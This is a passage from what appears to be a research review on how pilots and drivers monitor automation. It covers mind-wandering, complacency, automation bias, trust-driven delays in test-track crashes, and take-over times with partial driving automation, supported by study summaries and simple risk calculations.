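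The pilots chose their own level of automation and only 24 answers came from the lower level, so the comparison between levels is weak. Pilots may also have been reluctant to admit to daydreaming, although most did. Casner and Schooler think the study underestimates how often pilots' minds wander on real flights, because the arrival was short and busy and the pilots knew that someone was evaluating them.

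The findings are partly reassuring, because pilots mostly let their minds wander when the flight didn't need their full attention and concentrated when they were about to miss a target. But this strategy works only if pilots can see trouble, and in a silent failure everything can appear to be going to plan. At Amsterdam, the first minute after the autothrottle entered the wrong mode looked like a normal descent, the kind of period when the pilots in this study were most likely to be thinking about something else. Casner and Schooler also warn that making automation work better may simply give pilots more time for unrelated thoughts.

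The two researchers followed this up with *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015), a study of pilots who had to monitor a flight. According to UC Santa Barbara, where Schooler works, pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to 50% of the time when nothing interrupted them, and these thoughts often led them to miss events. Pilots missed a quarter of the callouts they were supposed to make. Talking to controllers or configuring the aircraft's systems helped to limit fatigue, but also caused pilots to miss things. People monitoring automation may therefore miss an event because their minds have wandered or because they are busy with other work when it happens.

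### Does more automation make failures worse?

Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, describes four stages at which automation can help with a job: directing attention to relevant information, diagnosing the situation, deciding what to do, and doing it. A warning light helps with the first stage, while an autopilot's work extends to the last. The degree of automation rises as automation takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

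In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. At higher degrees, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but when it failed, they performed worse and tended to know less about the situation. These problems were most likely to appear when automation went from helping people understand the situation to choosing an action for them.

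Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the idea in 2020. They had studied licensed operators in realistic simulations of nuclear power plants, which are far more complex than most laboratory tasks, and did not find the expected trade-off. They argued that designers should not assume it applies to such work. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the data showed no effect of the degree of automation but did not properly test the theory.

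The trade-off is therefore best understood as a tendency in controlled experiments. Trained operators who work in teams, with procedures and many sources of information, can recover in ways that a student at a single screen cannot. But the pilots who crashed at Amsterdam and San Francisco had all of these too, and a simulation with only a few failures can easily miss a problem that affects one crew in a thousand.

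### When is it sensible to look less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that none of the complacency experiments had yet demonstrated complacency, because none had set a standard for how often people should look. Someone watching several things has to divide their attention among them, and it makes sense to look less often at something that rarely goes wrong. The 1993 experiment measured only how many failures people missed.

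A simple model shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that someone checks a gauge every T minutes, and that each check costs an amount c because it takes attention away from other work. Failures occur at an average rate of f per minute, and each one does damage d for every minute that it goes unnoticed. On average, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks, so:

cost per minute = c/T + f × d × T/2

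Frequent checks make the first part large, and infrequent ones make the second part large. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2c ÷ (f × d))

If failures become 100 times rarer and nothing else changes, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. Someone who was right to check every 6 seconds should now check once a minute. If an experimenter gives this person 10 seconds to notice each failure, they will miss five out of six and look highly complacent, even though they are checking as often as they should.

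Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a different objection in 2004. They called complacency a "folk model", a familiar label that passes for an explanation. If an investigator says a crew missed a falling airspeed because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it, the explanation is circular. No evidence could disprove it either, since an investigator can always call a crew complacent if they missed something and vigilant if they noticed it. The label can also end an investigation before anyone asks why the display was hard to read or why the manual omitted a dependency.

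Gawron quotes the US aviation safety database, which defines complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An investigator can't observe self-satisfaction after a crash, and whether an assumption was justified depends on what the crew had reason to believe.

Attempts to measure complacency as a personal trait have a similar weakness. Gawron describes an experiment in which 40 students completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation and then did three tasks like those in the 1993 study. Students with high scores for "complacency potential" were worse at monitoring the automation, but also at the manual tracking task. Scores on the questionnaire correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and everyday absent-mindedness (0.71), so it may have identified people who find it hard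 to concentrate on anything.

### The case for calling it a mistake

Defenders of the concept answer the charge of circularity by measuring how much people look separately from what they miss. In a 2005 study, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tracked the eyes of air traffic controllers who had an aid for detecting conflicts. Controllers who missed a conflict that the aid had failed to announce had looked at the radar less than they did when working without the aid. The eye tracking could have shown no reduction, so the reduction it did show helps to explain the miss.

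Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard is harder to meet. Elin Bahner, Manzey and a colleague tried to meet it in 2008, using an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. They knew which readings a person had to check to confirm each diagnosis, and found that participants generally checked fewer. But checking every one of those readings is not necessarily best, because the aid would then save people little work. Skipping some checks might be reasonable given the time it frees.

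The 1993 results offer some indirect evidence that people monitored the automation too little. The group with alternating automation caught 82% of the failures, while the others caught 33% with the same three tasks and the same average reliability. The others could presumably have caught many more if they had looked more often. Whether they should have looked more often depends on how much their tracking and fuel management would have suffered, and on how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with those tasks. Participants in a game like this have to guess how much each kind of error matters, although an experimenter can set those values.

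There are two further reasons to doubt that people outside the laboratory find the best interval on their own. First, the model assumes that they know how often the automation fails, but personal experience is a poor guide to rare events. A driver whose automation fails on one trip in 100 still has about a 5% chance of making 300 trips without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰). After 300 good trips, that driver cannot tell this system from one that is ten or a hundred times more reliable. Second, Wickens notes that some failures are so rare that a typical user never experiences one. Such a user may estimate the failure rate as zero, and under the model, the best strategy is then never to check.

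People must also judge how much damage a failure would do. If failures become 100 times rarer but each one does 100 times as much damage, the best interval between checks stays the same. People learn from experience how rare failures are, but they have only heard about the damage.

People also do not always respond to failures they have seen. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which participants could hand a simple sorting task to automation or do it themselves. Students did not use the automation less after it failed, and a third of the pilots in a later experiment kept using it the whole time it was failing. Riley measured use, not monitoring, but the result is evidence against the idea that people adjust closely to a system's reliability.

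Complacency is therefore a useful description when someone has measured how often a person looks and can explain why that is not often enough. Naming it as the cause of an accident explains very little by itself. A designer learns less from hearing that the crew at San Francisco were complacent than from knowing that the trainee believed the autothrottle would maintain the speed.

### Counting the failures that people miss

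Even if people do monitor reliable automation too little, they may still be safer with it. What matters is how many failures occur and go uncaught:

missed failures = number of trips × failure rate × share of failures that people don't catch

Suppose, for illustration, that an older system fails on one trip in 100 and drivers catch 80% of its failures. A newer system fails on one trip in 1,000, but drivers have come to trust it and catch only 30% of its failures. The first two rows of the table compare the two systems, and the others change one assumption at a time.

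| System | Failures per 1,000 trips | Caught | Missed per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Newer | 1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| Newer, but drivers never catch a failure | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Newer, but with a smaller gain in reliability | 3 | 30% | 2.1 |
| Newer, with drivers as watchful as before | 1 | 80% | 0.2 |

Drivers monitor the newer system much less well than the older one, but they miss about a third as many failures. That would hold even if they stopped monitoring entirely, because the newer system fails only once per 1,000 trips. This is consistent with the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues found, which concerns how badly people cope once automation has failed. A system whose failures people handle worse can still cause less harm overall.

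The newer system becomes the more dangerous one if its reliability improves too little to make up for the loss of monitoring. In this example, the share of failures that drivers miss rises 3.5-fold, from 20% to 70%. To be safer, the newer system must therefore fail less than 1/3.5 as often as the older one, or on fewer than one trip in 350. A system that meets this standard in its maker's tests may not meet it on the road, because drivers who trust it may use it in rain, in roadworks or on streets where it fails more often.

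It also reverses if missed failures become harmful enough. Drivers miss 0.7 failures with the newer system for every 2 they miss with the older one, so the newer system is more dangerous if its average missed failure is more than about 2.9 times as harmful. That could happen if drivers travel faster with it, or if they are so far out of the loop that they respond late to failures they would once have partly corrected. If people make three times as many trips with the newer system, they will miss slightly more failures in total, although each trip is safer.

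These calculations treat failures as separate events, but some have a common cause. A spoofed satellite signal or a faulty map update can affect thousands of vehicles in the same hour. Two systems with the same average failure rate may pose very different risks, because emergency services and other road users can cope more easily with scattered failures than with many at once.

The last row of the table shows why monitoring still matters even when the newer system is the safer choice. If drivers caught 80% of its failures, they would miss 0.2 per 1,000 trips instead of 0.7, so they would catch five of every seven failures they now miss. But they would have to watch as closely as they did with the older system, to find only one failure in 1,000 trips instead of ten.

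## Why do people see a contradiction and still follow the automation?

Making people watch does not ensure that they will act in time when automation fails. When researchers at Volvo Cars made drivers keep watching the road on a test track, more than a quarter still ran into an obstacle in plain view. Like the Air Canada captain who asked about the lights ahead but kept descending, these drivers had a cue and did not act on it in time.

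### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, describe three experiments with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve automated driving. Each spent about 30 minutes in a car that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled lead car almost perfectly, at up to 70 km/h. Then, on a curve, drivers could glimpse an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, before the lead car hid it again. When the lead car swerved around the object, drivers had about three seconds to avoid it.

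In the first experiment, 30 drivers got no reminders to pay attention. The researchers told them the car could drive itself for the whole trip, but that they should supervise it. The car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the object, so nobody crashed. Only one driver steered before the braking began. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, one of them for almost 40 seconds, and another driver slept through the event.

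In the other two experiments, the car neither braked for the object nor warned of it. The 16 drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their duty to supervise, and received a warning if they looked away for too long. Half an hour of training taught the 60 drivers in the third that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer. They received similar warnings, and half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

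The warnings did keep people's eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, drivers looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it:

| Experiment | Object | Hands on wheel required? | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
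| Third | Car | Yes | 5 of 15 |

The groups are too small to support strong conclusions about the differences between rows. Even the overall figure of 28% is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 39%.

An earlier mistake by the car did not keep all drivers from crashing either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not intervene. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may recover within 15 minutes, or that one kind of failure does not prepare people for another.

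### Who crashed?

After the event, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Those who crashed gave an average rating of 6.2, and the others 3.8. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) grouped the same 76 drivers by their ratings into 46 with high trust, 26 with low trust and four in between. All 21 crashes occurred in the high-trust group.

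This probably overstates the influence of trust, because the drivers already knew how the event had ended. A driver who has just hit a bag may explain their inaction by saying that they trusted the car, and one who steered around it may conclude that they did not. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not proof of cause.

The interviews suggest that many drivers were waiting for the car to act. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". Three others said they had realised early on.

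Drivers may have trusted the experimenters as well as the automation. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some drivers mentioned that this was a controlled test in which a collision would probably be harmless. That belief was reasonable because the track had no other traffic, a safety driver sat in the back seat, and the obstacle was a balloon or a bag. Drivers on a public road have much more reason to intervene, so fewer of them might crash. But they may also have had months of good experience with their car instead of half an hour, which could make them trust it more.

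The drivers who crashed had also watched the road less. In the third experiment, between 38% and 56% of them glanced away during each of the last three five-second periods before the object, compared with 7% to 25% of the others. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a related analysis that found about 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road over the whole drive. In the last two seconds, however, all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road. Looking at an obstacle just before reaching it is therefore not enough to prevent a crash, though earlier inattention may have contributed.

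### Do hands on the wheel matter?

In the second experiment, all 11 drivers who avoided the bag had taken hold of the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who hit it had. Drivers have to take hold of the wheel to steer, so the grip may be a result of deciding to steer. The difference therefore doesn't show that holding the wheel prevents crashes.

The third experiment tested this by requiring half the drivers to hold the wheel throughout. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who were free to let go. The requirement had no clear benefit, but the groups were so small that its true effect could be anywhere from lowering the crash rate by about 16 percentage points to raising it by about 29.

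Pipkorn and colleagues looked for subtler effects by timing the drivers' responses from video. They noted when each driver first looked surprised and when the driver began to steer. These are the median times before the car reached the object:

| Drivers | Looked surprised | Began to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on wheel required | 7.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Hands on wheel not required | 7.6 s | 1.6 s |
| High trust | 7.6 s | 1.1 s |
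| Low trust | 7.3 s | 1.9 s |

The top two rows cover only the third experiment, and the differences between them are well within what chance could produce. Drivers who already had their hands on the wheel did not steer any sooner. About half of all the drivers who crashed never steered, and none of them braked. Holding the wheel may still help in other failures. If the car suddenly steers the wrong way, for instance, the driver's arms may resist by reflex.

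Victor and colleagues write that the lead car swerved about 20 metres, or 3 seconds, from the object, while Pipkorn and colleagues write that the driver's own car was 60 metres away at that point. A car at 70 km/h covers 58 metres in three seconds, so 60 metres fits the 3-second figure, and the 20 metres may be the lead car's distance from the object. The difference matters because a driver who had only 20 metres would have had one second to respond, and a crash would reveal very little about what the driver expected. The two papers also give different times for when the object first came into view, 14 and 11 seconds.

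### Waiting for the car to act

High-trust drivers looked surprised about as early as low-trust drivers, but they began to steer 0.8 seconds later, or about 16 metres further on. Many had apparently noticed that something was wrong but relied on the car to handle it, which is an expectation mismatch.

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation based on predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and responds to prediction errors, the differences between predicted and actual input. When a driver approaches a stopped car, the car's image grows on the retina, an effect called looming. If the driver expected to keep a constant distance, the looming is a prediction error. The driver can remove that error by braking or by accepting that the gap is closing.

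A driver who expects looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer, has no prediction error to correct when it happens. Engström and colleagues describe a near-crash in which a driver approached a truck that was turning off the road. The truck's image was growing quickly, but the driver did not slow down, presumably expecting the truck to be gone in time. Another vehicle then blocked the truck's way, and the driver reacted only when the truck failed to clear the road.

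Automation can produce the same kind of expectation. People who use adaptive cruise control get used to seeing a slower car ahead loom for a while before their own car brakes. Looming that would alarm them in manual driving becomes normal, and the prediction error arises only when their car fails to start braking.

The braking in Victor's first experiment shows how late that can be. It began two seconds before impact, when the car was about 39 metres from the object, and could reach 5.5 m/s². The distance needed to stop is:

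stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 19.4² ÷ (2 × 5.5) ≈ 34 metres

A driver who expects the car to brake this late has no evidence that it won't until two seconds before impact. In those two seconds, the driver must notice that the car has not braked, decide to act, and steer. The 76 drivers in the later experiments had not seen the car brake for an obstacle, so they may not have expected any particular timing. Still, the later a system normally brakes, the longer a failed system looks like a working one.

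Other experiments also suggest that expectations delay action. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2019 simulator study by Giulio Bianchi Piccinini and others, in which the car ahead braked and adaptive cruise control silently failed to respond. Drivers using adaptive cruise control braked later than those using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic. In another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with partial automation than when driving manually, although there was little clear difference in when they first looked at the hazard.

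In predictive-processing terms, trust is confidence in one's predictions about the automation. A driver who is sure what the car will do gains little information by checking. That certainty could explain both why the drivers who crashed on the test track looked away more and why they acted later.

The theory is less able to explain why 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the drivers who crashed may have stopped predicting the movement of the car ahead from moment to moment, noticed the object later, or needed more evidence before acting. The experiments did not test these possibilities, and because the theory could explain almost any result, it gains little support from explaining this one. The evidence that drivers expected the car to act is stronger than the evidence for this account of how the brain produces the delay.

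### Looking without noticing

People can also look straight at something and not notice it because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count basketball passes in a video, and about half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. A driver who misses an obstacle this way believes the road is clear, and so sees no contradiction with what the automation is doing.

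Inattentional blindness may partly explain the crashes on the test track. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not perceived the object before the lead car swerved, and an eleventh was unsure. Yet all of them were looking towards it when it first came into view.

Failure to notice the object explains the last three seconds less well. Several drivers described seeing the object and waiting for the car to respond. Drivers who encountered the inflatable car looked surprised two seconds earlier than those who encountered the bag (8.5 seconds before reaching it, compared with 6.5), but they did not steer clearly earlier. If failure to notice were the main cause of the delay, the larger, more noticeable object should have led drivers to steer sooner.

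This evidence is only suggestive, because one person coded the surprise reactions from video, and someone can look surprised without having identified what is ahead. A better test would show two groups the same obstacle, after convincing one group that the car brakes for obstacles and the other that it does not. The second group should steer much earlier if expectation causes the delay, but the difference should be small if people fail to notice the obstacle. The training in Victor's third experiment partly resembled this test, but 27% of the trained drivers crashed, compared with 31% in the second experiment. The training apparently did not change what many drivers expected, so the comparison does not show which explanation is right.

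Researchers could also pause a simulation just after the obstacle appears and ask drivers what is in front of them. Drivers who can name the obstacle have noticed it. This matters for design because making an obstacle more conspicuous helps a driver who has not noticed it, but a driver who is waiting for the car to brake might take a highlighted obstacle as a sign that the car has the situation under control.

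### A fire that only one instrument showed

Unlike the drivers on the test track, pilots often receive advice from the automation, and that advice can be wrong. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had about two dozen pilots with experience of computerised cockpits fly a simulator whose automation sometimes failed to report a problem or reported one that did not exist. In one event, a message reported an engine fire, but the other instruments showed no sign of one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a real fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down.

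The evidence against a fire was strong for anyone who looked at it. Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten fire messages are true, and that each of the five other indicators independently misses one real fire in ten. All five would then miss only one in 100,000 (0.1⁵). With the message showing and all five indicators normal, the chance of a real fire would be about 1 in 11,000. The evidence would be weaker if several indicators relied on the same sensor.

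The pilots had some reason to shut down the engine. A real engine fire can destroy an aircraft, and airliners can fly with one engine shut down. Pilots also rehearse engine fires in simulators, where a fire message normally means an instructor has started the exercise. But shutting down a healthy engine leaves the crew with less margin if anything else goes wrong, and checking the other indicators would have taken only seconds.

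When explaining their decisions afterwards, some pilots remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. The same "phantom memory" appeared in a later experiment with two-person crews. People often fill gaps in their memory with what would normally have happened, and a real fire would normally have set off several indicators, so these pilots were not necessarily lying or making excuses.

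False memories like these also weaken the evidence from the test track, because drivers who later reported seeing or missing the bag may have misremembered. Eye tracking could at least have shown whether the pilots looked at the other instruments before they acted.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

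### Do people disregard the other instruments or never check them?

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may have read the other instruments and trusted the computer over them, or may not have read them. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes experiments with students that were designed to distinguish between these explanations.

In the first experiment, 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced when they needed to press a button. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always correct.

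Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two times in three (3.9 out of 6), although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six wrong instructions. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

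Students who believed the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks followed more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), and those who thought it gave more bad instructions followed fewer (−0.44). Students reported these beliefs after the session, so they may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done.

Skitka then told 70 other students what both the computer and the gauges showed, so they did not need to check. The students read about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each of which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. In a similar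 study with 69 students, a car's computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and the average was −0.01.

People's preference for the computer disappeared once it and the other source were equally prominent, so Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they do not check the alternatives. This fits the pilots' phantom memories of a fire, since pilots who had read the five normal indicators would be less likely to remember them showing one.

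The average for the engine story, however, combines two clusters of students, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges, so some people may discount other evidence even when it is in front of them. The written stories were also much easier than flying. Students didn't have to control a joystick or deal with an emergency, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was. A pilot has to estimate that reliability, and a driver with three seconds left has no time to compare sources.

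## How does a driver's attention change when the car steers itself, and how fast does it return?

Drivers on public roads look away more when the car steers itself. When they have to take over, their attention returns to the road well after their hands return to the wheel. On Volvo's test track, warnings kept drivers looking ahead 93% of the time.

### Where drivers look

Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT filmed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to find out whether drivers pay less attention the longer Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, is on. Their *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021) reports that as soon as drivers switched Autopilot on, they glanced down and at the centre of the dashboard more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%.

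*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021) analysed glances around 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations. Glances away from the road lasted longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving, and fewer of them were related to driving. The longest and most frequent were non-driving glances down or at the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 61 metres in two seconds. The glance data may understate how much drivers look away with Autopilot on, because a driver about to take over has some reason to look up.

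*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a year of eye-tracking data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, which employees also drove to work and at weekends. Glances inside the car were longer with steering assistance on, but shorter at higher speeds. Drivers apparently adjust their glances to the risk and treat steering assistance as lowering it.

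These findings don't prove that automation causes the inattention, because drivers choose when to switch it on. They may do so on easy stretches of road, or because they want to use their phone. Morando's comparison of the moments before and after drivers switched it on largely rules out easy roads as the explanation, but not the wish to use a phone.

### Four weeks with the same car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, worked with MIT to test whether attention also changes over weeks. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, expanded the trial to 29 drivers in three groups. They measured how much of the time on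 highways drivers spent on activities that needed their eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming:

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

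Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the last two weeks they were more than three times as distracted with it as at the start. Group C was highly distracted throughout. Its training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasised the system's limits. Its cars also had newer software, and its members drove more than twice as many hours, so the trial cannot separate the effects of training, software and driving time.

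The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes. Group B's distraction came almost entirely from activities such as eating and grooming, which took up 24% of those 36 minutes, or less than nine minutes across ten people. The group's use of phones and the car's controls fell.

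The best-known figure from this trial comes from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which originally reported that experienced users of Pilot Assist were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. IIHS later found errors in the video coding and corrected this to 17 times the likelihood at the start of the study. But in *Rinse and repeat*, the odds of taking both hands off are 17.4 times those of manual driving in the same weeks, and only 9.6 times those of the first two weeks with Pilot Assist. The 17.4 has a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 88 and applies only to group A, since group B kept at least one hand on the wheel practically all the time.

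In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3 and analysed the seconds around the car's reminders to hold the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, while the share spent looking at the car's display, which showed what Autopilot was doing, fell by 8. Drivers therefore looked at the road about as much as before. They may have behaved differently between reminders.

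### Watching for hazards that the car misses

Drivers can also miss hazards while they are trying to watch the road. In a 2018 experiment by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, people watched for hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected a much smaller share of the hazards and reacted more slowly to those they detected. They rated the task as demanding and stressful, which fits the theory that watching is hard work better than the theory that it gives people too little to do. In a later experiment, the same researchers found a more severe decline in automated than in manual driving.

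These participants knew that hazards would appear and had nothing else to do. A highway driver may go months without meeting a hazard that the car misses, and has a phone within reach. But a stopped lorry in the lane is easier to identify than many hazards in experiments.

Automation can also weaken drivers' responses before they have had months of good experience with it. In 1999, Dick de Waard and colleagues put drivers in a simulated car on an automated highway and had the automation miss a vehicle that merged in front. Half of the drivers did not retake control. No such car was on sale at the time, so they could not have learned to rely on it through long use. Like the drivers who hit the balloon car on Volvo's track, they may have expected the automation to act, or felt safe because they were in an experiment.

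### What take-over time measures

When a car asks its driver to take over, researchers measure take-over time from the request. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, and later when holding a device such as a phone. Age had no clear association with take-over time.

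The comparisons within a single study are stronger because they keep the simulator and the definition of take-over the same, whereas those between studies are only correlations. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) also cautions that participants knew they were in an experiment and that averages hide slow individuals. The slow individuals matter most, because "Collisions are outliers" in the distribution. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which take-overs without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

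A driver may take over quickly without understanding the situation. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied 14 drivers of cars with a hands-free system on real roads. When the system switched itself off, drivers' hands returned to the wheel in about 1.5 seconds, but their glances at the road began to recover only after 6.1 seconds, in which time a car at 110 km/h travels 186 metres. In the meantime, they looked back and forth between the road and the instruments, perhaps to find out what the car was doing.

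Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to take over, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with a hand on it. The slower time is more typical of this system, because drivers had both hands off for more than 75% of the time it was on, according to the same researchers' *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*.

Full recovery can take even longer. Linda Pipkorn and colleagues published a study in 2024 in which a hidden human driver stood in for the automation on public roads. Drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road when they believed the car was driving itself, compared with 75.4% when they drove manually. When asked to take over, they first looked at the instruments, and their attention to the road took more than 15 seconds from the request to return to its manual-driving level. At 110 km/h, a car would travel over 450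 metres in that time.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in a simulator, although its 34 participants had no other task to distract them. The share of time drivers spent looking at a tablet with the car's messages was about nine times as large during take-overs as in manual driving, and the share spent looking outside was about a quarter smaller. Their attention to the tablet then declined gradually during manual driving. Drivers looked away from the road during take-overs partly because the tablet showed the take-over messages and had a button for accepting control.

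Unlike the drivers in the road study, Cai's participants did not look outside significantly less during automated driving than during manual driving. They had no phone or reading material, but "looking outside" included looking at the landscape.

Take-over time is also a poor measure of how well someone drives afterwards. Kathrin Zeeb and colleagues found in 2016 that tasks such as reading barely delayed drivers' take-overs but made their steering worse. A newer meta-analysis by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, covering 51 studies, linked shorter take-over times to harsher acceleration and less steady lane-keeping, according to NRSO, a road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. Urgent situations probably cause both the quick take-overs and the rougher driving. Still, a driver who wrenches the wheel after one second has a better take-over time than one who checks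 the mirror and brakes smoothly after three.

### When no request comes

Mole and colleagues studied silent failures by making a simulated car's steering fail with varying severity while some drivers also did a mental task. Drivers responded sooner when the car veered more sharply, and later when they were mentally occupied. In severe failures the car also left its lane sooner, so faster responses did not necessarily make these failures safe. The researchers' model of these responses predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. *From Awareness to Intent* cites a similar experiment by Tyron Louw and colleagues, in which drivers occupied with another task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and left the lane more often.

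On real roads, researchers rarely know when a silent failure began, so they cannot calculate a take-over time. Wang and Zhou therefore examined how the gap to the vehicle ahead changed when drivers took over. Their dataset contains 16,446 take-overs by 364 drivers, with road video and vehicle data but no record of where drivers looked. They analysed 6,206 take-overs in which drivers stayed in their lane or continued to follow a vehicle, excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at red lights.

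In 2,031 of these cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead at the moment the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after take-over than it had been in the five seconds before. A simple calculation shows how this can happen even when the driver is already braking:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If both vehicles keep a constant speed, this falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the driver slows the car, relative to the one ahead, by more than:

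closing speed² ÷ gap

A driver closing in at 15 metres per second on a car 60 metres ahead has to brake at 3.75 m/s², about half of hard braking on a dry road, to stop the time to collision from falling. If the driver brakes more gently, they have taken over but the time to collision is still falling. In the take-overs that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

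Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the most dangerous take-overs. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was visible on video, but the car's recorded data showed it late, incorrectly or not at all. These may be silent failures that drivers caught, but the recordings cannot show which part of the system was responsible.

There is also some evidence that drivers notice when the automation brakes too little. Wang and Zhou built a model of how people brake after taking over and compared it with what the automation had done before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car ahead loomed faster than it would have under human braking. But including this difference only slightly improved predictions of when drivers would take over. The collection contains only cases in which the driver took over, so it cannot show how often drivers failed to.

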